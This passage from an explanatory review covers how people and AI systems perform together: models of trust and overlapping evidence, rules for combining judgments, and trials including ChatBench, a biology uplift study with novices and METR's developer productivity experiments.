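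w_H = (τ_H − αλτ_A) / (τ_H − α²λ²τ_A)

w_A = β × τ_H(1 − αλ) / (τ_H − α²λ²τ_A).

A rational worker has α = 1 and β = 1. If she and the AI are equally capable, both weights equal 1/(1 + λ), so she discounts both numbers for the evidence they share. A worker who completely neglects overlap has α = 0, which gives w_H = 1 and w_A = β, so she adds the AI's evidence to her own as if all of it were new.

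### A worked example

For a worker with full trust who neglects overlap, accuracy is Φ(r), with

r = (τ_H + τ_A) / √(2(τ_H + τ_A + 2λτ_A)).

The top of the fraction represents how strongly the combined evidence points to the right answer, and the bottom represents its noise. The term 2λτ_A is extra noise from double counting, because a misleading cue shared by both members enters the total twice.

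The table shows the formula's results for a worker with τ_H = 1, who scores 76.0% alone. The last column shows the same model's results for a rational worker.

| AI alone | Overlap | Team, worker neglects overlap | Team, rational worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63.8% (τ_A = 0.25) | 0.2 | 77.7% | 77.7% |
| 63.8% (τ_A = 0.25) | 0.8 | 75.4% | 76.2% |
| 84.1% (τ_A = 2) | 0.2 | 86.2% | 86.3% |
| 84.1% (τ_A = 2) | 0.5 | 82.9% | 84.1% |

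With little overlap, even the weak AI helps the worker, and ignoring the overlap barely lowers her score. With an overlap of 0.8, the weak AI adds little, and double counting lowers her score below what she gets alone. The strong AI helps her in both cases, but with an overlap of 0.5 the team does worse than the AI alone. The AI then already has all of the worker's cues and an equal number of others. She can't improve on its answer, so a rational worker would copy it.

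These cases illustrate the three regions into which Kong and colleagues divide all combinations of AI capability and overlap. In the region of **complementarity**, the team is the most accurate, which is synergy. In the region of **impairment**, the worker does best alone. In the region of **automation**, the AI does best alone. For a worker who neglects overlap, the team beats the worker once τ_A exceeds

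τ_H(β + 2λ − 2) / β,

and the AI alone beats the team once τ_A exceeds

τ_H [2β − 1 + √((2β − 1)² + 8βλ)] / (4βλ).

It is easier to see what these boundaries mean in terms of the AI's solo accuracy. With full trust and a worker who scores 76.0% alone, they work out as follows:

| Overlap | Team beats the worker if the AI alone scores | AI alone beats the team if it scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | anything above chance | more than 89.9% |
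| 0.5 | anything above chance | more than 81.6% |
| 0.8 | more than 70.8% | more than 77.7% |

As overlap grows, the range of AIs that produce synergy narrows from both ends and disappears at complete overlap. Kong and colleagues show that impairment and automation cover even more combinations when one answer is more common to begin with, as in disease screening.

A more capable AI can make the team worse. With an overlap of 0.8, a worker who starts using a very weak AI loses accuracy. The worker loses a little more as the AI improves, until the AI's new evidence begins to outweigh the double counting.

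But double counting does the worker little harm. With full trust and a solo score of 76.0%, it can lower her score by at most about 1.3 points, even with complete overlap. This fits the results of experiments, in which teams usually outperform people alone. Large losses must have another cause, such as giving the AI far too much or too little weight.

The model also predicts that, for any overlap above zero, a sufficiently capable AI will do better without the worker. This prediction assumes that she keeps combining evidence in the same way, because a worker who combined it rationally would never make the team do worse than the AI alone.

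It also depends on overlap staying roughly constant as AI improves. If a more capable AI draws more cues at random from the same pool, it picks up familiar and new ones in the same proportions, and λ doesn't change on average. Amin and colleagues therefore treat overlap as a property of a field of work that may stay stable across generations of models. They acknowledge that it could change if an AI gets new kinds of evidence, such as data from another sensor, or if people start paying attention to different things. Developers could also reduce overlap deliberately by training an AI to predict what people miss.

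### When less trust helps

Undertrust can protect a worker who double-counts. With the weak AI and an overlap of 0.8, full trust lowered the worker's score from 76.0% to 75.4%. If she instead gives the AI 0.285 of full weight, a figure from the ChatBench data below, the team scores 76.2%, almost exactly what a rational worker would achieve. She still fails to notice the overlap, but she gives the repeated evidence so little weight that it does no harm.

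With the strong AI and an overlap of 0.2, the same undertrust lowers the team's score from 86.2% to 82.7%, below the 84.1% that its better member, the AI, scores alone. Without the undertrust, the team would have had synergy. Double counting contributes little to the drop.

In yes-or-no decisions, only the ratio of the two weights matters. It follows from the formulas that a worker who neglects overlap makes exactly the rational decisions if her trust is

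β = τ_H(1 − λ) / (τ_H − λτ_A).

This gives 0.25 for the weak AI with high overlap and 1.33 for the strong AI with low overlap. In the second case, she would have to trust the AI more than fully to make up for her mistake. Kong and colleagues prove that undertrust never helps once the AI is at least as capable as the worker. As AI overtakes people on more tasks, fewer teams will benefit from undertrust. An organisation that encourages scepticism about every AI may protect its experts from weak tools but lose accuracy with strong ones.

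### How much weight people gave to two chatbots

Kong and colleagues estimated these quantities from ChatBench, a dataset in which 643 online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. They used data from 315 workers who answered each question alone and stated their confidence before consulting an AI. Each worker had one of two models from 2024, GPT-4o or Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. The analysis covers 2,199 cases in which the AI recommended a definite answer.

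The AI raised workers' accuracy by 21 points, from 61.2% to 82.4%. Workers with GPT-4o scored 85.1%, significantly below GPT-4o's 88.4% alone, so this team was in the automation region. Workers with Llama scored 79.5%, compared with 78.7% for Llama alone. That difference could easily be chance, so this team was on the boundary between complementarity and automation.

Kong and colleagues estimate that workers gave the AI's evidence only 0.285 of the rational weight (95% interval 0.246 to 0.322). A second method gave 0.254. Given the same combination of right and wrong answers from worker and AI, workers with GPT-4o and workers with Llama ended up right about equally often. They seem not to have trusted the better model more, but each worker saw only one model and so couldn't compare them.

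To measure the benefit of better-calibrated trust, Kong and colleagues simulated a rule for cases where the worker and the AI disagreed. The rule chose whichever answer was more likely to be right, based on the worker's confidence and the AI's accuracy on that question over up to 50 attempts. With GPT-4o, the rule chose the AI's answer in about 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the real workers, and raised accuracy by 2.6 points to 87.7%. But copying GPT-4o every time would have raised it by 3.3 points. With Llama, the rule did 1.4 points worse than the workers. Kong and colleagues suggest that the workers could read the model's reasoning and spot some of its mistakes, while the rule used only two rough numbers.

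The estimate of undertrust needs some caution. The "rational weight" assumes that a worker knows how strong the AI's evidence is, but Kong and colleagues measure that strength by repeating each question many times, while the workers saw only one conversation. Some of what looks like undertrust may be a reasonable response to not knowing how often the AI would get that question right. The estimate also depends on how the analysis treats questions that the AI always got right or always got wrong, which made up about 62% of cases. Other choices gave estimates between 0.22 and 0.37, all far below 1.

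The data give much less support to correlation neglect as an explanation. Kong and colleagues' preferred method puts the overlap at only 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama, which leaves little evidence to count twice. Overlap was about 0.20 in mathematics, 0.04 in physics and zero in moral reasoning. Their other method gives much higher overlaps, 0.48 for GPT-4o and 0.37 for Llama, and reverses the order of the two models. The two estimates of awareness also differ, at 0.32 and 1, though both rule out complete neglect. On this evidence, workers with GPT-4o fell short mainly because they followed it too rarely. A field with more overlap, such as radiology, would be a better test of double counting.

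### What the linear model leaves out

The model is a large simplification, as Kong and colleagues say. It assumes that the worker knows how capable she and the AI are, although many workers don't. It also assumes that she gives the AI the same weight on every question. A real person may trust an AI on algebra and distrust it on geometry, or learn over a week where it tends to fail. The Llama result suggests that such case-by-case judgement can help more than an accurate overall level of trust.

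The model also assumes that the AI passes on all its evidence in a form the worker can use. But a chatbot may give a wrong answer in confident prose, or a right answer with a poor explanation. The worker can also ask the chatbot questions, but the model leaves out this exchange, as well as any division of the task between the two and any answer that neither would have reached alone.

Even when the team completely ignores overlap, it never does worse than both of its members in the model, because the model uses smooth bell curves and a single pair of weights. Real errors may come in patterns that make a sensible way of combining opinions fail badly.

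### Combining judgments by formula

One way to avoid human misjudgement of the AI is to have each member answer separately and combine the answers with a formula. In 2022, Steyvers and colleagues used a statistical model to combine answers on recognising objects in photographs, a task where people outperformed the machines, and found synergy. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, tried a simpler formula on a task where people were the weaker members.

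One study used 100 summaries of neuroscience papers. GPT-4 had written a second version of each with altered results, and the task was to pick the original. In total, 171 neuroscience experts gave 503 answers and rated their confidence. The AI team members were three sizes of Llama 2, a family of language models that Meta released in 2023. Each model picked the version whose wording it predicted better, and the size of the difference served as its confidence. All three models did slightly better than the experts.

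The formula turns each member's answer into a signed number, x, which is positive for one version and negative for the other, with confidence as its size. It then estimates the probability p that the first version is genuine:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b_H x_H + b_M x_M.

Logistic regression, a standard method, chooses the weights b from cases with known answers. Suppose the expert's weight is 0.02, the model's is 1, and b₀ = 0. If the expert picks the first version with a confidence of 80 and the model picks the second with a confidence of 1, the total is 1.6 − 1 = 0.6. The formula gives the first version a probability of 65% and picks it. If the model's confidence had been 3, the total would have been −1.4 and the formula would have picked the second version.

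Yáñez and colleagues fitted the weights on 99 summaries and tested them on the one left out, repeating this for all 100. Adding an expert improved all seven possible combinations of one or more of the three models. The researchers say this requires team members to be more accurate when they are more confident and to find different cases difficult. Both conditions held, and the models were more similar to one another than to the experts in which cases they found difficult.

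This is good evidence that a weaker human can improve a stronger AI's results, at least when the gap is small. Yáñez and colleagues chose models that were not the best available, because the others may have nothing to add to a far better member. Their statistical test treats the seven teams as separate results, although they share the same experts and three models, so its p-value (below 0.0001) overstates the certainty. The main limitation is that the experts never saw the AI's answers, so the experiment shows that their judgements contained useful information but not that they would have used an AI well.

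### Why no fixed rule works everywhere

Yáñez and colleagues needed cases with known answers to set the weights. Without such data, a fixed rule for combining the members' judgments can guarantee that the team never does worse than its less accurate member only if the rule essentially always follows the same member. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove this in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* for rules that turn the members' probabilities of a yes into one yes-or-no answer, such as averaging the probabilities or following the more confident member. They assume that each member's probabilities are calibrated, so that, for example, the answer is yes in 75% of the cases where the member gives 75%.

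A small example, built by the method in their proof, shows how averaging can fail. It has 18 cases:

| Number of cases | Person's probability of yes | AI's probability of yes | Right answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 75% | No | 54% |
| 2 | 75% | 33% | No | 54% |
| 1 | 33% | 100% | Yes | 67% |
| 1 | 100% | 33% | Yes | 67% |
| 6 | 100% | 75% | Yes | 88% |
| 6 | 75% | 100% | Yes | 88% |

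Both members are perfectly calibrated. For example, the person gives a 75% chance of yes in eight cases, and six of them are yes. Each member alone gets 15 cases right, but averaging their probabilities leads to a yes in every case and gets only 14 right. Following the more confident member gives the same result.

The rule fails because calibration describes each member separately. In this example, the answer is always no when one member gives 33% and the other gives 75%, but neither could know this from its own record. Someone who had studied the table would get all 18 right. The table shows how the members' errors are related, which a rational person needs to know and real people usually don't.

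The theorem therefore doesn't conflict with the synergy that Yáñez and colleagues found, because their formula learned its weights from past answers by both members. Peng and colleagues identify such learning as one way to get reliable gains, and a system that learns which images to pass to a person also uses it. Independent errors are another way, but nobody can guarantee that a person and an AI will make errors independently.

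The theorem also leaves one narrow exception, in which a rule follows one member but lets the other overrule it when completely certain. For example, a doctor might accept an AI's diagnosis unless she sees an obvious mistake. The certainty has to be justified. Even 95% confidence isn't enough, because a member who is 95% confident may still usually be wrong when the two disagree.

Peng and colleagues prove that every collaborative rule fails in some possible situation, but they don't show how common such situations are. Their proof covers yes-or-no questions scored by accuracy. When predictions are scored by squared error instead, averaging the two members' probabilities never does worse than the worse member. Still, the theorem gives a reason teams could fall short even if people had no biases.

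### Separating two kinds of loss

When a team does worse than its better member, its people may have followed the AI too often or too rarely overall, followed it in the wrong cases, or both. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) offer a way to separate the losses from these two problems. They object to the usual definition of appropriate reliance as following the AI only when it is right. Nobody knows at the time which answers are right, so even a perfect decision-maker would sometimes fail this standard.

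Instead, they define reliance as the share of disagreements in which the person chooses the AI's answer. The appropriate level is the share that a rational person would choose with the same information. Their method uses four scores:

- **R₀**, the baseline, is the score of whichever member is better alone.
- **R**, the benchmark, is the score of a rational person who picks between the two answers case by case.
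- **Rᵐ** is the best score that a rational person could achieve while following the AI exactly as often as the real participants did.
- **B** is the participants' actual score.

The difference Δ = R − R₀ is the most the team could gain over its better member. Reliance loss is (R − Rᵐ)/Δ, and discrimination loss is (Rᵐ − B)/Δ.

In an invented example, a person and an AI each judge the same 100 yes-or-no cases. They agree on 60 and are right on 50 of those. They disagree on the other 40. Of these, 30 are ordinary cases, where the AI is right 90% of the time, and 10 are visibly unusual cases, where it is right 20% of the time. The AI alone would score 79 and the person alone 61, so R₀ is 79. A rational person would follow the AI in the ordinary cases and overrule it in the unusual ones, scoring 85. By the usual definition, that person would still be over-relying on the AI in the three ordinary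 cases where it is wrong.

Suppose participants follow the AI in 20 of the ordinary cases and 5 of the unusual ones. They score 74, which is better than people alone but 5 points worse than the AI. They followed it in 25 of the 40 disagreements, instead of the appropriate 30. A rational person who followed it 25 times would have chosen only ordinary cases and scored 81. Of the 11 points between the participants and the benchmark, 4 are reliance loss and 7 are discrimination loss. Divided by the possible gain of 6 points, these losses are 0.67 and 1.17.

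The participants in this example need to tell ordinary cases from unusual ones more than they need encouragement to use the AI. An experimenter looking only at the team's score would miss this. Guo and colleagues applied the method to three well-known experiments and found sources of loss in each that the original researchers had not considered. Kong and colleagues link trust in their model to reliance loss, and awareness of overlap to discrimination loss. The match is loose, because people can follow an AI in the wrong cases for many reasons besides double counting.

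The method requires the person's answer before they see the AI's, which many experiments don't record. It also treats the better of the two answers as the limit on what the team can achieve, so it suits advice on fixed choices better than open conversation. It breaks down the losses but doesn't predict how much a remedy would recover. In the example, participants who copied the AI every time would recover 5 points, but only those who learned to recognise the unusual cases could score above 79.

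## Do tests of the AI alone predict what people achieve with it?

Tests of an AI alone predict only roughly what people achieve with it. A benchmark gives the AI a complete question and scores its answer. People using the AI have to work out what to ask, judge the reply and act on it, and the team can lose accuracy at any of these steps. Experiments that measure the same AI both alone and when people use it show that its evidence often doesn't reach the worker intact, although Kong and colleagues assume in their model that it does.

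### The same questions, alone and in conversation

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) turned a standard benchmark into conversations. Kong and colleagues later used the resulting dataset to estimate workers' trust. The 396 questions come from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that developers have widely used to report their models' abilities. For the main study, the researchers recruited 650 online workers in the US and paid them $5 each, plus 10 cents per right answer. Every worker answered three questions alone and nine with a chatbot, which ran on either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. About half could use the chatbot straight away, while the rest had to try each question alone first. All the workers could write whatever they liked to the chatbot, but they couldn't copy and paste the question.

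Chang and colleagues also tested each model alone, 50 times on every question. In "letter-only" tests, a common format for leaderboards, the model had to reply with just A, B, C or D. In "free-text" tests, the model received the question and the answer options with no further instructions and could reply at any length. GPT-4o then picked out the final answer from the reply. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The letter-only figures are for tests with five example questions in the prompt, and the last column is for workers who could use the chatbot straight away.

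| Subject | Model | AI alone, letter only | AI alone, free text | People alone | People with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary maths | GPT-4o | 74 | 99 | 78 | 92 |
| | Llama | 43 | 88 | 81 | 86 |
| High-school maths | GPT-4o | 49 | 85 | 41 | 70 |
| | Llama | 30 | 64 | 45 | 62 |
| College maths | GPT-4o | 44 | 73 | 28 | 52 |
| | Llama | 30 | 41 | 40 | 46 |
| Physics | GPT-4o | 96 | 97 | 55 | 84 |
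| | Llama | 57 | 62 | 46 | 67 |
| Moral reasoning | GPT-4o | 80 | 72 | 73 | 79 |
| | Llama | 31 | 49 | 79 | 72 |

The AI's letter-only score differed from the team's accuracy by 21 percentage points on average, and its free-text score differed by 10. In high-school mathematics, the letter-only test greatly understated how useful GPT-4o was to people, while the free-text test overstated it. Neither format could have predicted the result for moral reasoning with Llama, where people already knew most of the answers and the team scored far above the AI.

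The gap between the two models was also smaller when people used them. GPT-4o beat Llama by 25 points on average in the free-text tests, but people using GPT-4o beat people using Llama by only 9 points, or 5 if they had tried the question alone first. Chang and colleagues point out that this could change a buyer's decision. A small model that runs on a phone may be good enough if the much larger one adds only 5 points in practice.

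Predictions for individual questions were worse. The correlation between the AI's free-text accuracy on a question and the team's accuracy was about 0.45. If both had measured the same thing, the correlation would have been at least 0.88, even allowing for the small number of people who answered each question. Adding people's unaided accuracy raised the correlation to 0.63 at best, which leaves about 60% of the variation unexplained. Some of that is noise, but an evaluator who knows how well the person and the AI each do alone still can't reliably predict which questions the team will get right.

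### Where the conversations lost information

To find out what went wrong, Chang and colleagues used a separate instance of GPT-4o to label the conversations. It labeled only 34% as following the pattern a benchmark assumes, in which the person asks the question more or less as written, the AI answers, and the person submits that answer.

In over 300 conversations with GPT-4o and 116 with Llama, the person gave a wrong answer to a question that the AI had got right in all 50 solo attempts.

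| What the AI told the person | GPT-4o | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 36% | 23% |
| A wrong answer | 21% | 43% |
| No clear answer | 43% | 34% |

In most of these failures, then, the person never received a right answer, rather than rejecting one. The usual cause was the person's first message, which was not a close rewording of the benchmark question in 69% of these conversations with GPT-4o and 58% of those with Llama. Many people asked a related but different question, for example by leaving out a number needed to solve a mathematics problem.

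Conversation could also help. When people correctly answered a question that the AI alone almost always got wrong, the AI had given the right answer in nearly half of the conversations. The way the person asked seems to have led the AI to an answer it rarely reached alone. In other cases, the person noticed the AI's mistake, more often with Llama. Overall, people with GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o alone on 57% of questions and better on 15%. People with Llama did worse than Llama alone on 39% and better on 44%.

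These losses need different remedies from the losses in Kong and colleagues' analysis, which covers only cases where the AI recommended a definite answer. The earlier formula for a person who reviews an AI's answers, T = A(1 − f) + (1 − A)c, shows why if A now means how often the AI is right in conversation with that person. In an invented example, an AI scores 90% on a benchmark, and its users reject 5% of its right answers and correct 20% of its wrong ones. If the AI did equally well in conversation, the team would score 87.5%. If incomplete questions lower its accuracy in conversation to 75%, the team scores about 76%. Persuading the users never to reject a right answer would then recover less than 4 percentage points. Helping them ask complete questions, or training the AI to ask for missing information, could recover about 11.

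The design of *ChatBench* probably exaggerates the loss for people who can paste in their question, such as a student with a worksheet. Chang and colleagues disabled copying to imitate people who have a question in their heads, as a patient with a pain does, and they regard the free-text test as a good estimate of what someone who pastes in the question would get. The experiment also used paid workers, multiple-choice questions and two models from 2024. Newer models may be better at guessing what a person left out or at asking for it, but the experiment didn't test them.

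Bean and colleagues at Oxford found a similar gap in a trial where members of the public used chatbots to make medical decisions. The models alone did far better than the people using them. Medical decisions are a harder test of conversation than mathematics questions, because patients who don't know which symptoms matter may not mention them. Medical training doesn't necessarily close the gap, since doctors in the 2024 GPT-4 trial gained almost nothing from using the model, even though it outscored them.

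### Novices in a laboratory

A chatbot may also give good answers that people can't put into practice. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, studied 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to find out whether language models could help novices acquire skills that someone might misuse to produce a virus. Models had already outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting.

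From June to August 2025, the participants worked in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The first group had the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models, and the staff who judged the results didn't know who was in which group.

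Four people with language models (5.2%) and five with the internet alone (6.6%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, which was the main outcome. On the easiest of the three, growing cells, 68.8% of the language model group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded (p = 0.059). Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was larger (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant (p = 0.025). But this comparison is less reliable, because people may drop out of the two groups for different reasons.

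So few people finished the sequence that the trial could have missed a large effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without language models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with a completion rate with language models anywhere from about a quarter of the rate without them to more than twice that rate.

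Other measures suggest that the models helped somewhat. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the people with language models reached the step than of those without. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated a 1.42-fold improvement on a typical task (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison. Together, the results suggest a modest gain at the early stages, smaller than the benchmark scores might have implied.

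Records of what participants did help explain the difference. The models often made mistakes on a task that required analysing genetic sequences, and these were hard for novices to notice. People with language models requested their first materials sooner than those without, but requested the right ones at about the same rate. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because videos can show skilled hand movements. People who used the models more didn't do better on the cell task. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with language models came to see them as less helpful, while those without them became more convinced that they were missing out.

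The trial has no AI-alone arm, since a language model can't handle laboratory equipment. It measures how much AI adds to what a person with an internet connection can do, while the benchmarks measure only the text-based part of the work. The trial also provides limited evidence about current models. GPT-5 became available on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, and developers have released much stronger models since. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, because later models, better tools or more practised users could change it.

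### Developers who expected to be faster

Unlike the novices, the participants in the best-known trial of AI in software development had a great deal of expertise they could apply to the models' answers. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on the large software projects in the study. The researchers work at METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems.

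The developers listed 246 real tasks that they wanted to do, most of them bug fixes and new features. For each task, a random draw then decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They reported how long each task took, including any changes that a reviewer asked for, and the researchers calculated

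S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1.

Before starting, the developers expected AI to reduce the time their tasks took by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had reduced it by 20%. The measured result was a 19% increase, so a task that took two hours without AI took almost two hours and 25 minutes with it. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted time savings of nearly 40%.

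Models of that time did very well on programming benchmarks, and earlier experiments with artificial tasks had found that AI made developers 21% and 56% faster. In the experiment with the larger gain, the developers wrote a basic web server, a task that probably resembles much of what the model saw in training. A human-AI test can therefore mislead in the same way as a benchmark if its tasks are too neat. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, many of them specific to experts working on large projects they knew well. They didn't have the AI attempt the 246 tasks by itself, so the trial can't test for synergy.

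The result was surprising in 2025 but is now dated. Becker and colleagues stressed that it didn't show that AI was useless in other settings or that later models wouldn't speed up the same developers.

### When nobody wants to be the control group

METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. The developers used newer tools than in the first experiment, including agents that can work for some time without supervision.

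| Experiment | Developers | Change in time with AI (S) | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new estimates point to a gain, though neither rules out a loss. METR thinks they probably understate the gain because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. A growing share of developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably led more developers to refuse.

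Random assignment can't correct for tasks that never enter the experiment. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI would cut the time by 5% on 70 of them and by 60% on the other 30, an overall saving of about 22%. If the developer submits all of the 70 but only half of the 30, the measured saving would be about 15%. If the developer submits none of the 30, it would be 5%.

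After the random draw, some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people give up on the tasks that are slowest by hand, the remaining times without AI look too short, which again understates the AI's benefit. Developers who ran several agents at once, or did other work while an agent ran, also found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

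So refusals did distort the human-alone arm, and they probably made AI look less helpful than it was. This is uncertain because developers held back the tasks on which they *expected* AI to help most, and the 2025 trial had shown that their expectations could be badly wrong. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analysis of the new data, estimated a speed-up of 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% on all tasks. If these estimates are right, the expectations were partly right too, and the missing tasks would probably have raised the average, though by an unknown amount. METR calls its own data very weak evidence for the size of the change since early 2025.

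People's own estimates of how much AI helps them can't replace a comparison with a group that works without it. In a later survey of 349 technical workers by METR (2026), the median respondent claimed that AI made them three times as fast. The median estimates of how much more *valuable* their work had become were between 1.4 and 2 times. Speed and value can differ because people with AI may do quick jobs that weren't worth doing before, such as building an unnecessary interactive chart. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier mistaken estimates, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Seven people claimed a tenfold gain on at least two measures. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample may also overrepresent enthusiasts.

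METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, which might persuade more people to accept the no-AI condition. It could also set the tasks itself, so that developers can't hold any back, though it would lose the realism of the original trial. Assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI would partly solve the problem of withheld tasks, but even more people might refuse to join.

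Hong and colleagues had less trouble with their human-alone arm. Their participants were novices with no established way of doing the work, the laboratory blocked AI tools on its network, and only 4 of the 76 people in the internet group reported using AI to study. A human-alone arm is therefore still feasible where people don't yet depend on AI. Once they do, unaided work may no longer be a realistic option for employers either. It would then be more useful to compare the team with the AI alone, or with the same people using last year's AI, and neither comparison requires anyone to give up AI.

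### Can simulated users stand in for people?

Human trials are slow and expensive, and the models often change before the results appear. A simulated user, a language model that plays the human's part in an interactive test, could hold thousands of conversations a day, but it has to reproduce people's mistakes as well as their questions.

Chang and colleagues used GPT-4o to simulate the user. They told it which benchmark question it was trying to answer and let it talk to the AI. They also tried IQA-EVAL, a simulator from other researchers with a more detailed prompt, and trained their own simulator on the real conversations about 237 of the questions. They tested all three on questions outside that training set and compared the simulated accuracy on each question with real users' accuracy. The table shows how well each method predicted the accuracy of people using GPT-4o and of people using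 Llama.

| Method | Correlation, GPT-4o | Correlation, Llama | Average error, GPT-4o | Average error, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone, free text | 0.49 | 0.61 | 20 points | 20 points |
| IQA-EVAL | 0.50 | 0.43 | 18 points | 22 points |
| Own simulator, untrained | 0.41 | 0.39 | 19 points | 23 points |
| Own simulator, trained | 0.63 | 0.65 | 15 points | 17 points |

Without training, the simulators were hardly better at predicting people's results than pasting the question into the AI, and with Llama they were worse. They greatly overestimated how well people would do because they seldom made human mistakes. Training on real conversations helped, but an average error of 15 points is still larger than most of the differences an evaluator would want to detect. The trained simulator also had an easy test, since the questions were new but the subjects, kind of worker and two AIs were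 the same as in training. It might do worse with a different task or a newer model.

Two studies in 2026 compared simulated users with real ones on τ-bench, which tests AI agents that handle customer service for a shop and an airline. The agent can look up and change orders or bookings, and a language model normally plays the customer. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave all their information at the start, were seldom unsure what they wanted, and quietly changed course when the agent made a mistake, where a real person might have complained. This made the agent's job easier, so it succeeded more often than it did with people. The simulators also rated the agent higher than people did.

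Zhou and colleagues combined six measures of similarity into an index from 0 to 100. The best simulator scored 76.0, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The index gives a customer's writing style as much weight as task success. The best simulator scored only 45 for style, which may not matter to an evaluator who just wants the success rate. The simulators came closer to people on success rates. With GPT-4o as the customer, success rates differed from those with people by 9.6 points on average, compared with 8.1 points between groups of people. But this comparison averages over tasks of similar difficulty, so errors on individual tasks can cancel out.

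More capable models didn't reliably simulate customers more realistically. Four small models that their developers had trained to behave like users or sound human did worse than most of the general-purpose models, which suggests that models have to be trained on the task itself.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of simulator alone could change an agent's score. The same agent completed 67% of the shop tasks when Claude 3.7 Sonnet played the customer and 76% when Claude 4.5 Sonnet did. An evaluator who changed the simulator between two tests could mistake the higher score for an improvement in the agent.

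The researchers then gave 18 of the tasks to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They had picked three tasks at each of six success rates with simulated customers, from 0% to 100%, so the simulated average was 50%. With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time. The typical error at a given level of difficulty was 15 points, larger than the 4.8-point gap between the averages. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on the tasks it had always failed with simulated customers, and 39.0% of the time on those where its simulated success rate was 60%.

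Some of the first difference is probably due to chance. Each task had only five simulated runs, and if a task's true success rate were 30%, all five would fail about one time in six. Selecting tasks where every run failed therefore makes the simulator's success rate look lower than it is. The overestimate on moderate tasks is harder to explain this way.

The simulated customers also represented some people better than others. The typical error was 11.7 points for American speakers of standard English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent itself succeeded less often with the second group, at 39.4% against 50.6%. An evaluator using only simulated customers would have missed this difference between the two groups.

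Simulating people seems to work better when there is no conversation. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a review of how researchers validate simulated people, includes a study of 70 survey experiments in which the average effects GPT-4 predicted had a correlation of about 0.85 to 0.94 with the real ones. In a survey experiment, everyone reads the same text and answers once, and unusual answers largely average out. When someone works with a chatbot, each message affects what the AI says next, so one vague message can change the whole exchange.

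Simulated people can also choose more sensibly than real people do. *LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates* (Justus and Baber, 2025) found that, in a simple game about whether to cooperate, two larger language models agreed with expert judges much more closely than 30 ordinary participants did. To predict what ordinary people will do with an AI, an evaluator needs a simulator that makes the same good and poor choices they do.

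For now, simulated users can help developers find obvious faults before they recruit anyone. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, recommend them for this rapid screening but not as a replacement for real participants. Simulated users can't yet fully account for the difference between an AI's standalone score and a team's result, and the evidence from *ChatBench* suggests that developers must first run a human study to make them accurate. A developer who has already run one could train a simulator on its conversations, use it to test small changes to the same product, and then check a sample of its predictions with new participants.

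### What a standalone score is good for

An AI's standalone score measures the result that matters if the AI will run unattended and the test resembles the work. For a human-AI team, the score provides the AI-alone baseline. It can also show that the AI lacks a skill altogether before anyone pays for a trial.

A model's score on its own gives some guidance for choosing between models. In *ChatBench*, GPT-4o alone scored 25 points higher than Llama, and people using GPT-4o did at least as well as people using Llama in every subject. But that is a large gap, and it shrank to between 5 and 9 points when people used the models. At the same rate, a 3-point lead on a benchmark would shrink to about one point or less. Differences in how the models explain their answers or respond to vague questions could easily outweigh that.

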